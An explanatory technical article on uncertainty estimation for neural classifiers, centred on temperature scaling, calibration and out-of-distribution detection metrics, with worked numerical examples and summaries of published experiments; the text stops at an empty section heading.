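# Temperature Scaling, Input-Gradient Sensitivity and Reconstruction Error as Uncertainty Estimates for Neural Classifiers

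## What a classifier's confidence is and how an uncertainty score is judged

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. Training fits the network's weights to labelled examples. The trained network returns a class for any input of the right format, even one unlike everything in its training data, and some of its answers are wrong. Uncertainty estimation attaches a number to each answer to indicate how far a user can rely on it. A hospital could use this number to choose which scans to pass to a doctor.

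Three methods produce an uncertainty score with little computation and without changing the trained classifier. Temperature scaling rescales the classifier's output probabilities. Input-gradient sensitivity measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. Reconstruction error is the distance between the input and a copy made by an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses the input and rebuilds it. Each method either starts from the confidence that every classifier already produces or offers an alternative to it.

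### From logits to confidence

For each class k, the last layer of the network computes a raw score, the logit zₖ. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, and dividing each by their total, 58.3, gives the softmax probabilities 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The classifier answers "cat", and its confidence is the largest of these probabilities, 93.6%. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap g between the logits and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). A two-class classifier whose gap is 4 on every input therefore has a confidence of 98.2% on every input. If it is right on only 90% of them, its confidence is too high. This can happen because the softmax formula makes the probabilities add up to 1 but does not make the confidence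 match how often the classifier is right.

Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which pushes confidence upward. This loss is −log p (with natural logarithms), where p is the probability on the correct class. For a correct answer with a gap of 4 the loss is 0.018; widening the gap to 8 cuts it to 0.0003, and no finite gap brings it to zero. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further by raising its confidence. On new inputs, more of its answers are wrong, and the extra confidence can raise the average loss. For a classifier that is right on 90% of new inputs, the average loss is 0.33 at a gap of 2.2 (a confidence of 90%), 0.42 at a gap of 4 and 0.80 at a gap of 8. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection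 of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss on the test images rose because its probabilities got worse.

### Stating a probability and ranking inputs

An uncertainty score can be judged on calibration or detection. Calibration means that stated confidence should match accuracy, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Detection means ranking doubtful inputs below safe ones so that a threshold can separate them. It depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order has no effect on it. A score can do well on one criterion and badly on the other, as an example with just five predictions can show.

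| Prediction | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 3 | yes | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 4 | yes | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 5 | no | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated on these five answers, since four of them are right, but it does not distinguish the wrong answer from the others. Score B is lowest for the wrong answer, so a threshold of 0.955 separates it from the other four. However, Score B is a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is right, because it averages 0.97 when the accuracy is 0.80.

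*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports datasets on which a model's confidence hardly differed between its right and wrong answers, and notes that such a model can still be well calibrated on average. Improving calibration can even make confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs) with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below one. Label smoothing improves calibration, but the chance that a random correct answer received higher confidence than a random wrong one fell from 90.1% to 81.4%. They explain that label smoothing and similar methods lower confidence across all examples, and so erase information about which examples are hard.

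*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports the pattern of score B. A classifier of handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise, which is absurd as a probability. But a randomly chosen digit image still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

### Four measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well a score does the first of these jobs, stating a probability. It sorts n predictions into bins of similar confidence, compares the accuracy in each bin with the mean confidence there, and averages the differences, weighting each bin m by its number of predictions nₘ:

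ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

If 60 of 100 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.65, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%. In the table of five predictions, with bins of width 0.1, the ECE is zero for score A and 17% for score B. The ECE depends on the choice of bins and has estimation error because it is calculated from a finite sample.

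Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss averaged over held-out examples instead of training examples. It depends on both calibration and ranking. If the five predictions come from a two-class problem, score A has an NLL of 0.50 and score B has an NLL of 0.62, because B's single confident mistake adds −log 0.05, or 3.0, to the sum before averaging. A score of 0.95 on the four correct answers and 0.55 on the wrong one would do better than both, with an NLL of 0.20. Zhu and colleagues give the general rule that the expected loss splits into a calibration part, a part that grows when inputs with different true probabilities share one score, and a remainder that no classifier can remove. Score A has no calibration part, but it does have the second part because it gives every prediction the same score.

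AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a score ranks inputs. For out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, it is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD input, which is one from a source other than the training data. Guessing gives 50%. If three familiar inputs score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two OOD inputs score 0.95 and 0.50, the familiar input scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 67%. AUROC can also compare correct answers with wrong ones in the same way. On the five predictions, it is 50% for score A, where all pairs tie, and 100% for score B.

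A system in use needs a single threshold, but AUROC averages over all of them. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. If 950 of 1,000 familiar images score above 0.62, and 347 of 1,000 OOD images do too, FPR95 is 34.7%. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) reported that figure in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* for the plain confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier, with cropped images from another photograph collection as the OOD inputs. The same test gave a much better-looking AUROC of 95.3%. The contrast was greater for one CIFAR-100 classifier tested against random noise, where they found an AUROC of 84.3% and an FPR95 of 99.2%. Most familiar images scored higher than the noise, but almost all the noise scored higher than the least confident 5% of familiar images, so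 a threshold low enough to accept the other 95% also accepted almost all the noise.

Neither ranking measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 inputs in 10,000 are OOD and the detector's FPR95 is 34.7%. It rejects about 65 of the OOD inputs and 495 familiar ones, so only about one in nine rejected inputs is OOD.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Low confidence can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inputs that do not determine the label, and epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would Settle the Swahili question and not the coin toss.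 They also borrow an example about weather forecasts. A forecaster can be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50% on one day, but unsure of her 20% estimate for another day because she has too little data. Uncertainty about the stated probability itself is called second-order uncertainty.

A softmax output does not distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. A classifier may assign 50% confidence to a digit drawn halfway between a 4 and a 9, or to a letter from an alphabet that never appeared in training.

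The usual shorthand, "irreducible" for aleatoric uncertainty and "reducible" for epistemic, needs qualifying in both cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when one feature describes each input and separate cleanly when a second is added, so aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given description of the input. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data of the same sort may never reduce epistemic uncertainty. In its construction, every training input has the value 0 and a label set by a coin flip, while a hidden bit fixes the label of any input with the value 1. A million more examples at 0 leave the hidden bit at even odds, but one example at 1 reveals it. Likewise, training a classifier on more data from its old source need not make its answers about inputs from a new source any more trustworthy.

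### Changed inputs, unknown classes and adversarial inputs

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train and tune a model and the data it receives in use. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) divides it into covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the classes stay the same, and semantic shift, in which new classes appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a driving system, for which nightfall is a covariate shift and a bicycle is a semantic shift if the training data had none. The two shifts call for different responses. The classifier should still label a car at night as a car, with a confidence that reflects the poorer view. It should reject the bicycle, because none of its classes is correct.

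Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has deliberately chosen to make a model err. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a negative film review that a text classifier labelled correctly until one word was changed from "this" to "that", after which it labelled the review positive. Yang and colleagues count such inputs as covariate shift, since the true label stays the same. They still need separate treatment when an uncertainty score is judged. A test set can estimate how often darkness or camera noise makes a classifier err, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that cause errors and can also search for inputs on which the score fails. A good AUROC on photographs of unknown objects is therefore no evidence that the score resists attack.

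### What makes the three methods heuristic

Temperature scaling, input gradients and reconstruction error are post-hoc methods, meaning that they apply to a trained classifier without changing its weights. They are also heuristics, in the sense that none of them contains a probability distribution over weights, which would give the plausibility of other networks that fit the training data about equally well, or over inputs, which would give the probability of the present input. Each method therefore needs an assumption to connect its score with error. Temperature scaling assumes that new data resemble the held-out data, input gradients that the output changes steeply where answers are unreliable, and reconstruction error that an autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar inputs poorly. In exchange, the methods need little computation. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*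 (2026) describes post-hoc calibration as adding almost no computation and as a strong baseline on data like the training data.

Methods with a probability model need more computation or memory but give more detail about uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network treats the weights as random variables and averages its predictions over all settings that the training data leave plausible. The exact calculation is infeasible for modern networks, as *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) explains, so approximations are used in practice. An ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points, and its memory use grows with their number. A Gaussian process places a distribution directly on functions, and with common choices its variance grows away from the training inputs. Two networks can average to 50% because both output 50%, or because one outputs 99% and the other 1%. Total entropy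 is 0.69 in both cases, but in the second the networks' own entropies average only 0.06, and the remaining 0.64 is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. A single classifier cannot supply this split. The split is also not always reliable, since Young proves that disagreement within an ensemble can shrink to zero while the epistemic uncertainty stays the same. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave an approximately Bayesian classifier increasing amounts of familiar data and found that its detection of OOD inputs declined towards that of an ordinary classifier.

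### The baseline: maximum softmax probability

The simplest detector uses the confidence itself as the score and rejects every input below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline and tested it on images, text and speech. Some of their results:

| Familiar data | OOD data | AUROC | Mean confidence on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
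| Handwritten digits | typeface characters | 85% | 92% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 75% | 65% |
| Newspaper text | weblog text | 61% | 93% |

In the first three rows, what the input is changes. The classifier in the last row labels parts of speech. Its classes stay the same, and the style of the text changes so little that the score is not much better than guessing.

Li and colleagues still called MSP highly competitive in 2025, so it is the natural standard for any new score. Its absolute performance is weak, however. Across 14 image models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they found an average FPR95 above 60% for MSP and other scores computed from logits. They attribute the errors to the fact that logits measure uncertainty about which known class fits, while the detector's task is to determine whether any of them does. A familiar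 photograph that shows several objects gets a low confidence, and the models were as confident about images of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as about familiar images.

Better probabilities would not fix this, as Zhu and colleagues illustrate with two bell-shaped classes on a line. If the classes are equally common, with centres at −2 and +2 and standard deviations of 1, the exact probability of the right-hand class at a point x is 1 / (1 + exp(−4x)). It is 50% at x = 0 and 98.2% at x = 1. At x = 10, which is eight standard deviations from the nearest centre and far outside any likely training set, it differs from 100% by less than one part in 10¹⁷. A classifier that learned these probabilities perfectly would be least confident midway between the classes and most confident about the inputs furthest from its training data.

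## Temperature scaling: fitting one number to held-out data

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained classifier's logits by the same positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax. It fits T to held-out labelled data to calibrate the classifier on similar data.

### Fitting and applying the temperature

The procedure has four steps.

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights no longer change.
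2. Run it on the calibration set, typically a few thousand labelled inputs that training did not use, and store the logits.
3. Find the T that gives the scaled probabilities the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on those inputs.
4. Divide the logits of every later input by this T before applying the softmax.

The scaled probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a higher T evens them out, and a lower T sharpens them. For the cat, dog and horse logits of 4, 1 and 0, T = 2 lowers the confidence in "cat" from 93.6% to 73.6% and raises the other two probabilities to 16.4% and 10.0%. As T grows without limit, all three approach one third. A user who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total, as Mattei and Loureiro show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026).

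Dividing the logits by a positive temperature doesn't change which one is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. The order of inputs by confidence also stays the same with two classes, but it can change with more. For example, at T = 1 an input with logits 3, 2 and −10 has a confidence of 73.1%, below the 78.7% of an input with logits 3, 1 and 1. At T = 2 the first has 62.2% and the second 57.6%. Temperature can therefore affect how well confidence ranks inputs, and some detectors use very large temperatures for that reason.

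### Where the optimum lies

The derivation is simpler in terms of β = 1/T. Let zᵢⱼ be the logit of class j on calibration example i, and yᵢ the true class of that example. The average loss over n examples is

L(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ log Σⱼ exp(β zᵢⱼ) − β zᵢ,yᵢ ]

Differentiating the logarithm gives an average of the logits, weighted by the scaled probabilities pᵢₖ:

dL/dβ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₖ pᵢₖ zᵢₖ − zᵢ,yᵢ ]

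At the optimal T, the derivative of the held-out loss with respect to T is zero, so the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected under the scaled probabilities. An overconfident classifier puts too much probability on the classes with the largest logits, which makes the expected average too high. Raising T lowers the expected average until the two agree.

The second derivative of the loss with respect to β is the average variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities. Variance is never negative, so the loss is convex in β and any local minimum is also a global minimum. Guo and colleagues found the optimum with a standard solver in about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second.

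In two situations, no finite positive T minimizes the loss. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit raises confidence to 100%. This can happen by chance: a classifier with 90% accuracy gets all of 20 examples right 12% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, so that scaling can only lower confidence. If the true class's logit is on average no higher than the others, the loss instead keeps falling as T grows, and the fit gives every class the same probability.

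Guo and colleagues also derive the formula from the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. They choose the class probabilities for the calibration examples that maximise total entropy, subject to the constraint that the total expected logit equals the total true-class logit. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier λ gives log pᵢₖ = λ zᵢₖ plus a constant for each example, which normalises to the softmax with T = 1/λ. Temperature scaling therefore uses the labels only through the average true-class logit, and makes the probabilities as even as that constraint allows.

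### A worked example

Take again the two-class classifier with a logit gap of 4 and a confidence of 98.2% on every input, and suppose that it is right on 90% of the calibration set. Scaling changes the gap to 4/T, and the confidence equals 90% when

1 / (1 + exp(−4/T)) = 0.9, so 4/T = ln 9 = 2.197 and T = 1.82

The optimum condition gives the same answer. If the logits are 4 for the predicted class and 0 for the other, the true-class logit averages 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Under the scaled probabilities, the expected logit is 4p, where p is the scaled confidence. The two are equal at the optimum, so p = 0.9. Scaling cuts the NLL from 0.42 to 0.33 and the expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.2% to zero.

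The example also illustrates the maximum-entropy argument. The constraint requires only that the predicted class receive 90% probability on average. Giving it 100% for the nine correct predictions in every ten and 0% for the wrong one would satisfy the constraint and identify every mistake. Maximum entropy instead gives it 90% in all ten cases, so right and wrong answers have the same confidence after scaling, as they did before.

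A classifier's decisions don't determine how confident it is. In *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy*, Khandale (2026) studies the average probability that a two-class classifier gives to the class it rejects, which some researchers use to estimate the lowest achievable error rate. He proves that changing T can move this average to any value between 0 and 50%, provided no logit gap is zero. For a classifier separating animals from artefacts in CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.15% to 19% as T rose from 0.25 to 5, while the test error stayed at 1.45%. The calibration set therefore determines the level of confidence, and T stays the same if later data differ from that set.

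### The 2017 experiments

Mattei and Loureiro trace the single factor to the statistician D. R. Cox, who used it in 1958 to test two-class forecasts. He took an estimate of β far from 1 as evidence of poor calibration. Guo and colleagues made the factor standard for neural networks after comparing old and new designs on CIFAR-100. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, misclassified 45% of the test images but had an ECE of only 4.9%. ResNet-110, with 110 layers, misclassified 28% and had an ECE of 16.5%.

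They then looked for design choices associated with overconfidence. ECE rose when they added layers or widened existing ones. Batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network during training, raised the ECE of a six-layer network while slightly improving its accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, and ECE kept falling as they strengthened the penalty well beyond the point of best accuracy. They did not claim to have shown that these choices cause overconfidence. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, however, cite later work in which newer architectures were better calibrated than the previous generation.

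The 2017 experiments compared temperature scaling with more flexible related methods. Platt scaling, from 1999, turns a two-class score z into the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))) and fits both a and b. With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to K classes by replacing the vector of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K matrix and b holds one offset per class. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of W, which leaves one scale and one offset for each class. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty software, points out that vector scaling, unlike a single T, can correct a classifier that is overconfident about only some classes. For 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, vector scaling has 200 and temperature scaling has one.

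Some of the resulting ECEs:

| Data (number of classes) | Unscaled | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (10) | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (100) | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% |
| Bird photographs (200) | 9.19% | 1.85% | 3.00% | 21.13% |
| ImageNet photographs (1,000) | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | did not converge |
| Newsgroup posts (20) | 8.02% | 4.11% | 4.61% | 9.10% |
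| Reuters news (8) | 0.85% | 0.91% | 0.66% | 1.58% |

The CIFAR rows are for ResNet-110. Reuters was well calibrated from the start, and scaling had little to correct.

Overfitting explains the failure of matrix scaling. On CIFAR-100 it fitted 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images, and because it can change the predicted class, it also raised the test error from 28% to 39%. On CIFAR-10, with only 110 parameters, it did almost as well as a single temperature. Vector scaling, with only 200 parameters for 5,000 images, did no better than a single temperature because it arrived at almost the same solution, not because it overfitted. Guo and colleagues found that its fitted scales were nearly equal across classes. The logits were therefore all inflated by a similar factor, which is consistent with cross-entropy training continually widening the gaps between them.

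Later researchers designed ways to restrain matrix scaling during fitting, and Mattei and Loureiro report that it can then compete with temperature scaling. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that preserves the predicted class for every possible input. A more flexible method that always preserves the predicted class must therefore be nonlinear.

### Inputs that need different corrections

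A low ECE after scaling means only that confidence is close to accuracy on average. Suppose half the inputs in the worked example are easy, with 98% accuracy, and half are hard, with 82%. The overall accuracy is still 90%, T is still 1.82, and the ECE is still zero, but the confidence is 8 points too low on the easy inputs and 8 points too high on the hard ones.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such groups without deciding in advance what they were. They tested 12 language models on four benchmarks, giving 48 model-benchmark pairs. For each pair they trained a small network to place inputs with similar confidence errors close together, then averaged the errors among neighbours. In 18 pairs, the calibration error in the worst region, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. Those regions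 contained 41% of the test examples on average. Temperature scaling lowered the overall error, but its effect within the regions was inconsistent, and it often made calibration worse where it had been good.

A single T can also fail when the groups differ in their logits. In the next example the two groups are equally large:

| Logit gap | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2.03 |
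|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 72.8% |
| 6 | 90.0% | 99.8% | 95.1% |

Minimising the NLL gives T = 2.03. This lowers the NLL from 0.48 to 0.39, mainly because mistakes at a gap of 6 add less to the loss, but it raises the ECE from 4.9% to 10.2%. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative, choosing T so that average confidence equals accuracy, which gives T = 1.46 here. Confidence is still 8 points off in both groups, in opposite directions. The correct temperatures are 1 for the first group and 2.73 for the second.

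Adaptive methods let the temperature vary with the input. Some train a small network to output the temperature. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) makes it a linear function of the input's confidence quantile (its rank among inputs by confidence) and fits two parameters by minimising the NLL. All of these methods preserve the predicted class because they divide all of an input's logits by the same positive number. A temperature that depends only on confidence can treat small and large logit gaps differently, but it cannot separate the easy and hard inputs of the earlier example, which have identical logits. Separating them requires other information about the input and enough labelled data to learn how that information relates to error.

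### Overlapping classes

Chidambaram and Ge identify a case where even the best T leaves the classifier badly calibrated. In their data, some classes overlap, so the same input can belong to either of two classes. They assume that the classifier fits every training label with high confidence and that its logits change little near many training points. In a region of overlap, such a classifier is therefore highly confident in whichever label a nearby training example has.

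Suppose there are 100 classes, and every input could equally well belong to either of two. The correct probabilities are 50% each, with an expected loss of 0.69. The classifier gives one of the two a very high logit and the other 99 classes the same low logit. Raising T can lower the favored class's probability to 50%, but the softmax then divides the remaining 50% equally among the other 99 classes, when all of it should go to the second plausible class. The expected loss is then 2.99, the lowest that any T can achieve. Assigning 1% to every class would give 4.61.

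They prove that even when T is chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to the amount of overlap and the logarithm of the number of classes. They contrast this with a version of Mixup, a training method that blends inputs and their labels in the same proportions. Under some further assumptions about the data, this version's error stays below a constant however much the classes overlap.

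The accompanying experiments are weaker evidence. On two heavily overlapping bell-shaped classes, the temperature-scaled network had an NLL of 4.30 and an ECE of 47%, against 0.82 and 19% for Mixup. But a very large T would give each class a probability close to 50%, and an NLL close to 0.69, so a temperature fitted properly to similar data should not give an NLL near 4.30. The search for T probably stopped well short of the optimum, in which case the comparison exaggerates how badly temperature scaling does.

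### Labels that hide disagreement

The usual calibration set has one label per input, often the majority vote of several people. Suppose that for some images, 60% of annotators say "cat" and 40% say "dog". A classifier that always predicts the majority label, "cat", is right on all of these images, so fitting the temperature pushes its confidence towards 100% even though 40% of annotators disagree. Labels from one randomly chosen annotator per image would not have this effect, because 40% of them would be "dog".

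Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the difference on two datasets that record many people's answers. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements per sentence pair on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the distributions of human answers, for three models on the images and three on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. In all nine cases, the temperature fitted to the human distributions was higher, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48.

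Dogah scored both temperatures by the Brier score, here the squared difference between the predicted and human probabilities, summed over classes and averaged over inputs, so lower is better. The temperature fitted to single labels scored worse by about 0.003 on images and 0.079 on sentence pairs. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a temperature, had similar gaps, so the problem is not limited to methods with one parameter.

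The large gap on sentence pairs probably also arises because the calibration examples were easier than those in ChaosNLI, whose creators deliberately collected ambiguous cases. On one part of ChaosNLI, the smallest language model still had an ECE of 24% against majority labels after the single-label fit, while the temperature from human distributions reduced it to 4%. A temperature fitted to the majority labels of similar sentence pairs should not leave such a large error. This mismatch is less of a concern for the image result, where the effect is small.

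### Language models as classifiers

A language model can act as a classifier if its prompt lists a fixed set of answers. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, label the options A, B, C and so on, run the model once without generating text, and apply the softmax to the logits of those letters alone. Temperature scaling then works as it does for an image classifier. They fit one temperature for each of three question types (multiple choice, yes/no and ratings) on kinds of task absent from the training data, and they keep T at 1 or above. Their released software also moves any probability of "yes" between 20% and 80% to the nearer of 19.9% and 80.1%, so the user sees a calibrated 55% as 80.1%.

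Training a language model to be an assistant tends to worsen its calibration. Mattei and Loureiro report that models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning or when they reason step by step. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) chose four open models for its experiments because all had gone through such alignment training and were notably poorly calibrated.

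How much temperature scaling helps depends on the task. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) tested models that return a probability for each option in one pass. Scaling lowered the ECE for nearly every model and task, but an ECE of 3.1% to 10.5% remained on social-science tasks such as judging politeness or emotion. Several fits on these tasks reached the highest temperature the search allowed, which happens when confidence carries little information about which answers are right.

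Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, report much larger errors. Eight language models rated texts from 0 to 100 on qualities such as formality or hatefulness, and a rating counted as correct if it was close enough to the human rating. After temperature scaling, the average ECE was still between 16% and 34%, depending on the model and how the researchers obtained its confidence. Platt scaling reduced it to 4% or less.

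The offset b in Platt scaling probably accounts for the difference. In this study the calibrated number is the probability that a rating is correct, and a temperature can move that number towards 50% but not past it. If a model is right on 25% of its ratings but its confidence is 90%, a temperature can at best bring that confidence close to 50%, whereas an offset can bring it down to 25%. The Brier scores fit this explanation. A constant forecast of 50% always scores exactly 0.25, and the temperature-scaled confidences scored between 0.22 and 0.26. Platt scaling did better, at 0.13 to 0.22, but Wang and colleagues note that its outputs collapsed into a narrow range around each dataset's overall accuracy. Such confidences are accurate on average but nearly useless for deciding which ratings to discard.

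Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, ran into the same problem with yes/no questions. They asked 12 language models whether one variable directly causes another, and computed confidence from the logits of "yes" and "no". Confidence was often close to 100% whether the answer was right or wrong. A temperature could lower it to match the models' accuracy. But with only two classes, this wouldn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so the wrong ones would be no easier to find.

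### Calibration temperature and sampling temperature

Most users of language models know temperature as a setting that controls how varied the text is. This sampling temperature is used in the same formula, with the model's whole vocabulary as the classes, but it isn't meant to calibrate the probabilities. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from its softmax probabilities, and the sampling temperature changes how often it draws unlikely ones. Users or developers usually set it by hand, without labelled data. A very low sampling temperature makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is right.

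The term "temperature scaling" is also used for a method that involves no calibration. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), it means drawing answers at several sampling temperatures and selecting among them. This solved more problems than drawing every answer at one temperature, with an average gain of 7.3 points across five reasoning benchmarks.

Raising T always makes a single softmax distribution more even, unless it is already uniform. Mattei and Loureiro show that when a model produces more than one token, raising T can make the distribution over whole texts less even. In their example, a text has two tokens, each 0 or 1. At T = 1, the first token is 1 with probability 51%. If the first token is 1, the second is about equally likely to be 0 or 1, but if the first is 0, the second is almost certain to be 0. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to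 0.33 increases the probability that the first token is 0 from 40% to 47%. More texts then have a predictable second token, so the entropy of the whole text falls from 1.077 to 1.058.

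## Why a fitted temperature fails when the data change

A fitted temperature encodes how accuracy related to the logits in the calibration set. It stays correct on new data only if a given logit gap still corresponds to the same accuracy.

For the two-class classifier whose gap is always 4, the fit gave T = 1.82 and a confidence of 90%, equal to its accuracy on the calibration set. Suppose the camera then goes out of focus, and the classifier is right on only 70% of the new images while the gap stays at 4. The confidence remains 90%, so the ECE rises from zero to 20%. The correct temperature for the blurred images satisfies

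1 / (1 + exp(−4/T)) = 0.7, so 4/T = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 and T = 4.72

The logits are the same as before, so a user who monitors only the classifier's output sees no sign of the problem. On the blurred images, the old temperature still gives a lower NLL than no scaling, 0.76 against 1.22. But a constant forecast of 50%, which uses no information about the images, would have an even lower NLL of 0.69.

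Some shifts leave the temperature correct. If the blur had also shrunk the gap to 1.54, the scaled confidence would have fallen to 70%, matching the accuracy. In practice, confidence often falls on degraded inputs, but less than accuracy does.

Scaling can also make the error in confidence larger when the data change. Suppose another classifier has a gap of 1 on every input, which gives a confidence of 73%, and is right on 90% of the calibration set. It is underconfident, so the fit gives T = 0.46 and raises its confidence to 90%. If its accuracy then drops to 70%, the scaled confidence is 20 points too high, while the unscaled confidence would be 3 points too high.

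### The 2019 comparison

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the experiment that later work on calibration under shift usually cites. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and fitted temperatures to undistorted images. They then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, at five intensities, producing 80 shifted test sets per dataset.

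They compared temperature scaling with several methods that average many predictions, including an ensemble of ten separately trained networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off. A third dataset had 37 million records of online advertisements, and the task was to predict clicks. They simulated shift in this dataset by replacing a growing share of the category labels in each record with random ones.

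The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 12.7%, 28.8% | 10.2%, 16.4% | 9.7%, 13.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9%, 18.0% | 7.2%, 12.9% | 11.3%, 14.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4%, 17.4% | 4.3%, 10.9% | 8.5%, 11.6% |
| Ensemble | 3.7%, 11.0% | 3.2%, 5.3% | 10.0%, 14.1% |

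On the images, temperature scaling remained better than no scaling, but its ECE rose steeply as the distortions grew, while the ensemble's rose much less. Members of an ensemble can disagree on a distorted image, which lowers their average confidence, whereas T is the same for every image. Ovadia and colleagues checked whether the ensemble did better only because it was larger. Doubling the filters in each layer of a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong shift, and an ensemble of five gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

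On the ad data, temperature scaling made the classifier's calibration worse. A fitted temperature below 1 would explain this, as in the example of the underconfident classifier, but the published results do not confirm it. Ensembles did not improve the ECE there either, although they had the best median Brier score.

Every method had more trouble when the shift introduced unknown classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on data that also included sequences from 60 other classes. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

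### Clouds over satellite images

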